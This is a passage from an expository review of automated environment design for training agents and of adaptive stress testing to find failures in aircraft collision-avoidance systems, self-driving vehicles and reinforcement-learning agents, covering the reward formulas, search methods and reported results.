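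Training made the designer better at finding useful levels. The share of environments that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to 31%, even as the agent improved. The share of physics games that revealed the governing formula in their opening text fell from 25% to 5%.

In a second set of experiments, the designer wrote simulated services such as banks and shops, with tools that the agent had to call. The largest model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, from 49.0 to 54.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench, all tests of tool use. Here Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with published scores from systems with different training data, budgets and test procedures, instead of retraining rival methods. One of these systems, AgentScaler, has a published score of 61.8 on τ²-bench at the same model size.

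### GenEnv: aiming for half the attempts to succeed

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, use separate language models for the agent and the teacher, which they call an environment simulator. The simulator writes a batch of task variations and the agent attempts them. If a fraction p̂ succeeds, the simulator's reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²)

Here α is the target success rate, set to 0.5, and β controls how quickly the reward falls away from the target. With β = 10, for example, the reward is 0.08 for a batch that always fails and 1 for a batch that succeeds half the time. At a target of 0.5, the reward ranks tasks in the same order as learnability, p(1 − p), because p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)².

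Guo and colleagues also justify the target by showing that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared size of the agent's learning update is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). The agent learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, GRPO has no better attempts to make more likely.

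The simulator learns by imitating its own past tasks, with more weight on those that earned a high reward. It ignores batches whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target. Within the remaining range, from 0.4 to 0.6, the example reward varies only between 0.90 and 1, so the filter affects what the simulator learns from more than the reward weighting does.

A second theorem shows that ranking tasks by p̂ becomes reliable as the number of attempts grows. The guarantee is loose and requires about 220 attempts at each task to distinguish a 50% success rate from an 80% one with at most a 5% chance of error.

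Guo and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter agent on five benchmarks and reported improvements of up to 40.3% over models of the same size. On BFCL, their agent did better than one trained on a fixed set of tasks from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, although that set was 3.3 times as big. This comparison is based on the number of training examples and excludes the compute needed to train the simulator.

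### COvolve: a game between growing populations

In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) go back to using an adversary that minimises the agent's return. They have OpenAI's GPT-5.2, without further training, write both the levels and the agents as Python programs for mazes, two-dimensional navigation and a driving simulator.

Each round begins with GPT-5.2 writing several modified versions of an existing agent. The program keeps the one that does best on the newest level and adds it to the population. It then records the success rate mᵢⱼ of every agent i on every level j, and finds the mixture of agents with the best worst case:

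p* = the probabilities p that maximise the minimum over j of Σᵢ pᵢmᵢⱼ

Finally, GPT-5.2 writes several new levels, and the program keeps the one on which this mixture does worst.

Suppose one agent succeeds 100% of the time on level A and 20% on level B, while another succeeds 40% of the time on A and 90% on B. Using the first agent in 38% of episodes and the second in the rest gives a success rate of 63% on both levels, while the better single agent has a worst case of only 40%. The program draws one agent at the start of each episode and may draw the agent that is worse at that level, so the mixture doesn't combine the agents' skills.

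The mixture's main benefit is that it maintained its performance on earlier levels as their number grew, whereas the newest agent often did worse on them. Both succeeded every time on three standard mazes that were not part of the search. In an unfamiliar town in the driving simulator, the mixture scored 0.71, the newest agent 0.62 and an equal mixture of all agents 0.13. These averages come from two runs. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the standard tests are much simpler than the levels their method generated.

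### SENTINEL: from failed runs to new tasks

A success rate shows how hard a task is, but not what went wrong. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use their agent's failures to decide what it should practise. The agent handles customer service for an online shop, including cancellations, exchanges and returns.

The loop has four steps:

1. The agent, called the Solver, attempts tasks and learns from them by GRPO.
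2. After every 12 batches, a Controller passes failed runs, along with some successful ones, to a language model, which looks for recurring errors. The agent may keep choosing the wrong version of a product, for example, or forget to ask the customer for confirmation.
3. A Proposer writes up to 10 new tasks that target those errors, such as an order containing several similar products.
4. The new tasks join the old ones, and training continues.

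The Controller also records which errors persist and which have disappeared, so the Proposer doesn't keep writing tasks for skills the agent has already learned.

On the shop section of τ²-bench, the untrained agent completed 66.4% of tasks. Training on general tasks written in advance raised this to 69.0%, while SENTINEL raised it to 74.9%. The probability of succeeding three times in a row on the same task rose from 43.2% to 51.2%. In another test, the agent reached 74.3% after first learning from recorded examples. Further training on general tasks lowered its score to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%.

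SENTINEL looks for failures in order to train the agent, but testers could also use its loop to identify recurring weaknesses. Its coverage would be limited because it builds only on errors that have already occurred. Wang, Lu and colleagues note that it may miss rare situations and suggest adding some human-designed stress tests.

### Training budgets and model families

Of the experiments here, only SPADE's games experiments have an explicit common budget for trained rivals, measured in iterations. Wang, Lu and colleagues used the same model, learning algorithm and hardware for SENTINEL and general training, but don't state a common compute budget that includes the Controller and Proposer.

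The evidence also covers few kinds of model. SENTINEL's results come from one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in one domain, and Guo and colleagues measure GenEnv's gains against Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues repeated SPADE's games experiment with a Nemotron model from Nvidia, but tested it only on the four sets of reasoning puzzles, where scores rose by 2.6 to 9.6 points. For COvolve, a single run with the weaker GPT-4.1 produced simpler levels and worse agents, though the mixture still did better than the newest agent alone.

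### Checking that an environment can be solved and scores correctly

Unlike a grid of walls, an environment written by a language model may have a program that crashes, an impossible task, or scoring code that rewards the wrong result.

COvolve depends heavily on a solvability check, because its designer gains most from levels that nobody can finish. In the mazes, the check searches for a route through the locked doors, using functions that GPT-5.2 may not change. In the navigation task, a similar search accounts for the agent's width. The program rejects levels that fail these searches. For driving, the instructions forbid oversized vehicles and anything else that may block the route. This keeps the road passable but doesn't guarantee that a car can avoid every collision, so a low score may come from an impossible scene.

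In SENTINEL, the Proposer carries out a sequence of tool calls in the simulated shop, then writes a customer request to match. Carrying out the calls first proves that the required result is reachable. The scoring code compares the final database with that result and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. However, the request may still be ambiguous. If it fits two products, an agent that reasonably picks the one not used in the reference solution fails. The Controller could wrongly classify this failure as a weakness in the agent and request more tasks of the same kind.

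GenEnv accepts a run for training if the agent's output has the right format, any tool calls work and the scoring code runs without an error. These checks don't test whether the reference answer is correct. Suppose the agent can solve every variation of an easy task, but half the reference answers are wrong. The agent's measured success rate is then 50%, which gives the simulator the highest possible reward.

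For games, SPADE's program loads each environment, starts it and tries a few actions. This catches crashes but doesn't test whether the game is solvable, so evidence that it is has to come from the agent's successes. A language model judged that 97–98% of the games were well posed and that 90–93% had a final answer that code could check objectively. The hint can also introduce errors, because its author reads the program and could describe a bug that gives away the reward. The hinted agent would then exploit the bug, and the designer would earn regret for it.

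SPADE's tool-use environments go through two more checks. The first runs the scoring conditions on the starting state and rejects an environment if a condition causes an error under every random seed tried. In the second, a language model looks for conditions that the agent can't meet or that are already true. The designer's instructions give examples of both faults. In one, the agent has to bring the stock of monitors to at least five, but the shop starts with eight. In another, the condition can never be met because the code looks for the word "laptop" in a list of structured records.

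Hint-based regret doesn't reward environments with impossible conditions, because the agent fails with or without the hint. It doesn't reliably detect conditions that are already true. The hint may still help with other difficult steps, so the environment can receive a high reward while the agent learns to skip a step.

Some scoring errors passed all of these checks. Liu and colleagues found instructions that specified which account to pay an invoice from, but the scoring code didn't always check the account. An agent that pays from the wrong account can receive the full reward, and training then makes it more likely to repeat the mistake.

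## Stress testing an aircraft collision-avoidance system

A tester with a finished system can search for failures directly, whereas a teacher has to avoid levels from which its student can learn nothing. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still developing it.

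ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tell the pilot to climb, descend or keep to a certain vertical speed. The relevant failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

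Near-collisions were already rare in simulation. Across nearly 6 million simulated encounters, their estimated probability was about 1 in 5,700 with ACAS X and 1 in 4,600 with TCAS. No design can remove the risk completely, because pilots take time to respond and a more cautious system would give too many unnecessary alerts. The developers therefore needed to know how the remaining near-collisions happen.

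### What the search controls

Lee and colleagues received prototypes of ACAS X from the FAA as compiled programs, which they could run but not inspect. They placed a copy in each simulated aircraft and left it unchanged. A reinforcement-learning program, the adversary, chose the disturbances (random influences on the encounter).

The disturbances in these experiments were the manoeuvres the pilots intended to make, such as turning or changing altitude, although disturbances can also include wind, sensor errors or the behaviour of other traffic. For two-aircraft encounters, a statistical model based on radar records of US airspace supplied realistic starting positions and the likelihood of each manoeuvre. The simulated sensors made no errors, and the pilots obeyed every alert, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

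The adversary looks for the most likely path to a failure. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulation, it tries to maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

over all paths that end in a near-collision. Without the likelihoods, the search would be too easy. A pilot who suddenly swerves into another aircraft can defeat almost any warning system, and a list of such cases would tell the developers little.

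### The reward, term by term

The adversary's reward has three parts:

- If the encounter ends in a near-collision, the adversary receives a constant, R_E, which is zero or more.
- If it ends without one, the adversary receives −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point.
- At every earlier step, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood.

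Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so among paths that fail, the most likely one has the highest total. The table shows three invented encounters of four steps each, with R_E set to 0 and d in feet.

| Encounter | Likelihoods of the disturbances | Sum of logarithms | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turns and a badly timed climb end in a near-collision | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | −4.6 | 0 | −4.6 |
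| One aircraft dives straight into the other | 0.5, 0.5, 0.001, 0.01 | −12.9 | 0 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary flight, passing 600 feet apart | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −2.8 | −600 | −602.8 |

The first encounter scores highest, although the second is an actual collision. Lee and colleagues give no extra reward for a worse failure, so the second encounter, the dive, scores lower because it is 4,000 times less likely than the first. The third encounter is the most likely of the three, but the penalty for missing outweighs this.

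The distance term matters most before the adversary has found any failure, because it gives a pass at 600 feet a better score than one at 2,000. Distance is an imperfect guide, since an aircraft 110 feet directly above another is not in a near-collision, while one 400 feet to the side at the same height is.

### Tree search when the state is hidden

Many search methods need to read the simulator's current state or return to an earlier one. Neither was possible here, because some of the ACAS X program's state was hidden. Lee and colleagues instead chose the seed for the simulator's random numbers at each step. Because the same seeds from the same starting position always give the same encounter, the list of seeds used so far can stand in for the state, and the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds up to it.

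The adversary explores these lists using Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and each branch adds one more. An iteration goes as follows:

1. From the starting position, the program follows existing branches. At each node, it takes the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average reward from that seed to the end of the encounter, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the program has tried the seed, and c sets how strongly the program favours seeds it has rarely tried.
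2. If a node has few branches for its number of visits, the program adds a new random seed and may follow that instead. With the settings for ACAS X, a node had about 25 branches after 100 visits.
3. When the program reaches a new node, it adds the node to the tree and finishes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It updates the averages along the path and saves the path if its total reward is the highest so far.

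Seeds that are close in value produce unrelated manoeuvres, so the program can't make a manoeuvre slightly sharper by changing its seed slightly. But every seed draws a manoeuvre from the realistic model, so absurd manoeuvres are rare from the start. The result is a list of seeds that a developer can use to replay the failure exactly.

The method can test a system without access to its internals. However, the surrounding simulator has to output how likely each disturbance was, as Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*.

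### Near-collisions with two and three aircraft

Lee and colleagues first searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near-collision in 18. The starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then chose the worst plausible manoeuvres, so this result is not an estimate of risk. In the other 82 encounters, there may have been no failure to find, or the search may have missed it.

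In several of the 18 cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. ACAS X would instruct the higher aircraft to climb, but by the time the pilot responded, that aircraft was below the other, so it climbed towards it. Other cases involved very fast turns or descents, or a pilot who first did the opposite of the instruction. Most had more than one cause. Lee and colleagues judged many of these combinations to be even rarer in real flight than their model implied, partly because the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that pilots receive.

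In the three-aircraft tests, the aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, all heading for the centre, and the search ran for 1,000 iterations per encounter. It found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The two-aircraft tests used different starting positions and a different search budget, so comparing the two results can't show how much harder it is for ACAS X to handle a third aircraft.

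One group of these failures exposed a weakness in ACAS X's own logic. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages to settle which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below. In these encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so they flew at the same vertical speed and kept closing on one another. The developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

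Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random simulation, giving each the same amount of time on a laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random simulation found none at any time limit they tried. They reported their findings to the ACAS X team and wrote that the results helped support the case for certification. RTCA, the body responsible for the standard, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

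### Encounters that only one system fails

A developer replacing an old system also wants to know whether the new one introduces failures. Differential stress testing runs two simulators with the same seeds, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. The adversary's reward is the final reward from the first simulator minus the final reward from the second, plus the log-likelihoods from both. If both systems end in a near-collision, the final rewards cancel.

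Like PAIRED's estimate of regret, this objective does not reward finding situations in which both systems fail. But the baseline here is a particular finished system, so differential testing can miss an encounter that neither system resolves but a better one could. Unlike regret, differential testing also favours likely encounters.

Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best paths for each, which gave 27,000 paths.

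| System under test | Baseline | Paths with a near-collision | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The search found 39% more failures for TCAS than for ACAS X, which Lee and colleagues find reassuring because random simulations had also shown ACAS X to be safer. The number of starting positions that led to failures is probably a better comparison, since paths from the same start may be variations on one failure. Neither number measures how often the systems fail in flight.

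The individual encounters are more useful to a developer. ACAS X alerts pilots later than TCAS does, which reduces unnecessary alerts. In one encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS warned both pilots early enough, but ACAS X did not. In another, two aircraft approached head-on at nearly the same height, and TCAS issued its first advice just as they crossed in altitude. It then reversed the advice, but because the pilots took time to respond, the aircraft crossed in altitude twice more and came too close. ACAS X warned the pilots slightly earlier and did not change its advice.

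### Cars at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing with one or two pedestrians. The car followed a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors.

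The researchers used deep reinforcement learning as well as tree search. A neural network received the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car and produced a distribution from which the simulator drew the next disturbance. The network could therefore adjust a movement gradually, which tree search over seeds cannot do. The penalty for ending without a collision was 10,000 plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

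The network found more probable collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. Koren and colleagues also report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but their figures support this in only two scenarios; in the third, it needed 43% as many. They multiplied tree search's average step count by 100 to account for the number of runs needed to be confident in the result. A single run of tree search took an average of about 18,500 steps to find a collision in the third scenario, compared with 800,000 for the network. In the other two, a single run still took more steps than the network.

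The same scenario produced the only collision that Koren and colleagues blame on the car. A pedestrian walked steadily from the pavement into its path, and the car ignored pedestrians until they had stepped into the road. The remedy would be to make the car take account of pedestrians on the pavement too. Koren and colleagues already knew about this weakness, so the result shows only that the search can find a real fault. They blame the pedestrian for the collisions in the other two scenarios, and those collisions suggest no improvement to the car.

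### Failures that are unavoidable or all alike

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) criticise the original reward because it leads to collisions that the car could not have avoided, and to the same kind of collision again and again. They changed the reward to address each problem in a separate experiment.

To assign blame, Corso, Du and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that defines a safe distance and the proper response when the gap becomes too small. A collision now counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen share of the encounter. The car had followed the rules in most of the collisions found with the original reward, but it broke them in every collision found with the new one, usually for more than a quarter of the time. The result depends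 on the accelerations and reaction times that the tester enters into the rules, which the researchers advise choosing with care.

To find more varied failures, they gave the adversary a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those it had already found. This test had two cars and two pedestrians, and coming within half a metre counted as a failure. In all 25 failures under the original reward, a pedestrian walked up to the front car after it had stopped. With the bonus, a pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in 4 the front car braked too little and in 6 the second car got too close to the first.

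The criticism is right about the plain reward in these tests, and the changes reduce the problem without removing it. The criticism applies less fully to the ACAS X experiments. Many of the near-collisions in those experiments depended on extreme flying, but the failed coordination among three aircraft was a fault in the system. Lee and colleagues also found several kinds of failure, perhaps because they ran a separate search from each of 100 starting positions.

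A high count of failures can still be misleading. Moss and colleagues tested the part of a flight-management system that predicts an aircraft's route from a list of waypoints. They counted a failure when a turn's stated length didn't match its angle and radius. In 5,000 simulated flight plans, adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures and random simulation found 5. But many of the failures arose because the flight plan had two identical waypoints in a row. Moss and colleagues also acknowledge that some failures differed only slightly, so there may be only a handful of underlying faults.

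### Finding a failure, the likeliest failure or the failure rate

Adaptive stress testing answers one of three questions that a tester can ask about a system that cannot be inspected from inside. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the three tasks as follows, where x is a whole sequence of disturbances and p(x) is its likelihood:

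- Falsification finds any x that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely-failure analysis finds the x with the highest p(x) among those that make it fail.
- Failure probability estimation calculates the total probability of all the x that make it fail.

Suppose one sequence of disturbances leads to a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and 500 others each do so with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Falsification could return any of the 501. A perfect search for the most likely failure would return the first, but that failure accounts for only 2% of the total failure probability of 0.0051, so fixing it would barely reduce the risk.

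Adaptive stress testing belongs to the second task. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) groups it with falsification and argues that such methods tend to settle on a single failure instead of exploring others. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability can accomplish all three tasks, because it requires finding failures, and the tester can then pick out the most likely one. When failures are rare, estimating their probability by plain random simulation takes very many runs, so researchers use methods such as importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for this.

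### Trucks and ships

The method has since spread to other vehicles. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its use for ships, where the disturbances may include weather forces. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues report what they describe as the method's first test on a commercial self-driving truck system. In the test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

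They compared it with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to produce varied sequences of errors. The model generates a batch of sequences and is then retrained on the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. The table shows the results after both methods were trained.

| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
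|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing was far better than the diffusion model at causing collisions, but its collisions resembled one another and were much less likely. Rewarding likely failures therefore doesn't guarantee that a search of limited length will find the most likely one. In trial runs, raising the penalty for not causing a collision from 500 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 45% to 96%, while the average log-probability fell from −2,465 to −5,360.

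In this experiment, "likely" means likely under an assumed distribution of sensor errors. Warner and colleagues used a distribution meant to represent the largest errors that a safety specification would allow, and did not measure the errors of a real sensor, so the probabilities don't show how often the truck would crash on the road.

Warner and colleagues classed five of the diffusion model's nine collisions as failures of the truck's planning software. They classed the other four as unavoidable because stopping in time would have required harder braking than the truck could manage. On average, though, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so an earlier software mistake could have contributed to some of the four.

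## Predicting which starting positions make an agent fail

Lee and colleagues could guide their search before finding any failures, because the distance between the aircraft showed how close each encounter had come to one. Some testers learn only whether the agent failed. If failures are also rare, nearly every test gives the same result, and the testers can't tell where to search next. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) guided their search with records from the agent's training. Earlier versions of an agent fail more often, and the records show where.

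### The cost of random testing

Uesato and colleagues tested agents in two simulators. In Driving, an agent steers a racing car, and a failure is a collision with a wall. In Humanoid, an agent controls the joints of a human body to keep it standing, and a failure is a fall. The tester chooses only the start of each episode, which is the shape of the track in Driving and the body's first pose in Humanoid. Chance affects the rest, so the same pose can lead to a fall on one attempt and not on the next.

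Five humanoid agents trained for just under 300,000 episodes each, and the most reliable version of each was kept. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so the chance of seeing no fall in n random episodes is (1 − 1/110,000)ⁿ. A tester who runs 10,000 episodes has a 91% chance of seeing no fall, and one who runs 110,000 still has a 37% chance. It takes about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than each agent was trained for.

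The problem is worse for physical systems. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a crash.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The failure predictor is a neural network that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting position. Collecting even 100 examples of falls from the final humanoid agent would take about 11 million episodes, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on episodes from the agent's own training. They left out the early episodes, when the agent failed from almost every starting position, and used the last 150,000 episodes in Driving and the last 200,000 in Humanoid.

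The network also receives how far training had progressed when the agent played each episode and, where it applies, how much random noise the training program was adding to the agent's actions to make it explore. The network can therefore learn that the same pose is less dangerous for a later version of the agent.

The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the failures of the final agent. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product:

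f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

In the product g(x)h(θ), g(x) is the difficulty of the start x and h(θ) is the weakness of the agent θ. Suppose g is 0.5 for an unbalanced pose and 0.005 for a stable one, while h is 0.2 for an early agent and 0.0001 for the final one. The unbalanced pose is 100 times as dangerous for both agents, but the early agent falls 2,000 times as often, so the network gets examples of dangerous poses 2,000 times as fast. The network may misjudge h for the final agent because it has seen few of that agent's failures, but this error changes every prediction for that agent by the same factor, so the ranking of the poses stays the same.

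Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, and a flexible network can learn some of the exceptions. But the network has little basis for predicting a failure that appears only in the final agent, such as a fall from a pose that every earlier version handled well.

### Finding a first failure

Failure search stops as soon as the agent fails. With a perfect predictor, the fastest method would be to run the agent repeatedly from the most dangerous start. Since the predictor makes mistakes, Uesato and colleagues draw a batch of random starts, 1,000 in Driving and 10,000 in Humanoid, and run the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent succeeds, they draw a new batch. Every start comes from the usual distribution of starts, but unlike adaptive stress testing, the search doesn't look for the most likely failure.

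The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find a failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

| Domain | Random starts | Starts chosen by the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 times (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 times (2,100–3,800) |

The saving in time is smaller because training the predictor and scoring each batch take time. For the median humanoid agent, random search would take 77 hours on average. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it was about 61 times faster overall. In Driving, it was 27 times faster. The number of episodes matters more on a physical robot, where episodes are slower and more expensive than in these simulations.

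Making the batches ten times as large sped up the search further, by a median factor of 1.7 in Driving and 2.4 in Humanoid. This is good evidence for the predictor, because a larger batch also makes it more likely that the search will select a harmless starting position whose risk the predictor has badly overestimated.

### Replaying and altering training failures

A simpler method, which needs no predictor, is to collect the starting positions from which the agent failed in training and run the final agent from each, most recent first. Prioritized Level Replay also returns to stored levels, but to train the agent. For the median humanoid agent, replaying failures took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, far fewer than random testing but far more than the predictor.

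For one of the five humanoid agents, the replay found no failures, although random testing showed that the agent still fell from other poses. It had learned to handle the poses that had earlier made it fall, so a tester who relied on the replay alone would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. When the replay found nothing, Uesato and colleagues switched to random starts, and the whole search took about 220,000 episodes. In Driving, they had trained the agents on harder tracks than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were therefore on tracks that could occur in the test, and none of these made the final agent crash.

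*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) developed the predictor into a tool called INDAGO. INDAGO can take a start on which the agent failed in training and change the features that most affect the predicted risk, instead of ranking random starts. It does this by hill climbing, which raises one start's predicted risk step by step, or by a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates many starts. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 tests for a parking agent, a walking humanoid and a driving agent.

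| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random starts ranked by a predictor, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Replayed training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Ranking random starts brought much smaller gains here than in the DeepMind study, and hardly any for the humanoid. But the agents were less reliable, which limits the possible gain. When about 1 random start in 100 causes a failure, no method can find failures more than about 100 times as often as random sampling. For the humanoid and driving agents, Biagiola and Tonella also counted a start as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten attempts, which excludes most failures caused by bad luck.

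Replay beat every other method in parking. Biagiola and Tonella then trained a second set of agents in easier environments, so that old failures would be less useful. Replay now found 1 failure in parking, 1 for the humanoid and 2 in driving, while a version of INDAGO found 3, 12 and 10. This version predicted how close the agent came to failing, so it could also learn from runs in which the agent nearly failed. In driving, for example, it predicted how far the car strayed from the centre of the road.

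When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training from the starting positions where their agents had failed, the agents learned to succeed from all of them. The tests had therefore exposed real weaknesses, and the same positions could serve as training levels. The experiment doesn't show whether the retrained agents became more reliable elsewhere.

Training records also go out of date. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran final agents from starts in the agents' training logs and found that the outcome had changed for 2.0% of starts in parking, 7.9% for a humanoid and 10.0% in driving. The percentages are low because most logged episodes were successes. Among logged failures, the final agent succeeded on about 60% in parking and for the humanoid, and on nearly 40% in driving. Some of the changes are due to chance. The DeepMind predictor accounts for ageing records because it also receives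 the version of the agent that produced each outcome, whereas INDAGO's predictor receives only the start and the outcome.

A search that begins from old failures may also return them unchanged. In one set of driving tests by Xu and colleagues, a genetic search found on average 36.8 failures in 50 tests, of which 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log. Xu and colleagues therefore count only new failures, so replaying logged failures scores zero by definition. This rule is sensible for comparing generators, but a developer still needs to know whether an old failure remains.

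### Estimating how often the agent fails

A developer deciding whether to release an agent needs its failure rate, which a single failure doesn't give. Uesato and colleagues estimate it with importance sampling, testing risky starts more often than they normally occur and giving each failure less weight. The estimate from n episodes is

estimated rate = (W₁C₁ + W₂C₂ + … + WₙCₙ) / n, where Wₜ = p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)

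Cₜ is 1 if episode t ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight Wₜ is the ratio of p(xₜ), the normal probability of the starting position, to q(xₜ), its probability in the test.

Suppose 1% of starting positions are risky. The agent fails in 1% of episodes that begin from them and never fails from the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so random testing produces an average of one failure in 10,000 episodes. If the test uses only risky starts, 10,000 episodes produce about 100 failures. Each risky start comes up 100 times as often as normal, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.0001.

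A real predictor gives many degrees of risk. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the true probability of failure. If two starts are equally likely under p(x) and one is four times as risky, it should therefore be tested only twice as often. If testing were fully proportional to risk, failures from the lower-risk starts would be rare and carry very large weights.

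In practice, the program draws a normal random start and keeps it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's value for f(x). It weights each failure by 1/√f(x) times the average of √f over a large random sample of starts. The program can compute this average from predictions without running any episodes. In the example, √f is 0.1 for risky starts and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.001. Each failure therefore has a weight of 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, the same as before.

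This method needed 750 episodes in Driving to have a 95% chance of coming within a factor of three of the true rate, compared with 11,000 for random testing. In Humanoid, it needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These are about 14 and 34 times fewer episodes, a much smaller reduction than for failure search, because estimating the rate requires many failures and must account for every region of risky starts.

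Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 versions still had no recorded failures, so random testing could not rank them. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select. Reliability had not improved steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

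### Coverage and new kinds of failure

The importance-sampling estimate is correct on average even if the predictor is inaccurate, as long as the test has some chance of using every start that can lead to failure. If the predictor in the example recognises only half of the risky starts and the test never uses the others, the estimate settles at 0.00005, half the true rate, and more testing doesn't correct it. Even when the test can use every risky start, a single estimate can be far off.

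Suppose the test uses the unrecognised starts once in 10,000 episodes. They make up 0.5% of normal starts, so a failure from one of them has a weight of 50, but such failures happen only once in a million episodes. Most estimates stay near 0.00005. If one such failure occurs in a test of 10,000 episodes, the estimate jumps to about 0.005, which is 50 times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces many failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions.

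Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor had good coverage, because any failures it missed would have made the estimates vary wildly. They compared the estimates with failure rates from 5 million random episodes in Driving and 20 million in Humanoid. The comparison is convincing for these two tasks, but a tester who can run 20 million random episodes doesn't need a predictor. Without such a check, a stable estimate may mean only that the test hasn't yet reached the failures the predictor missed.

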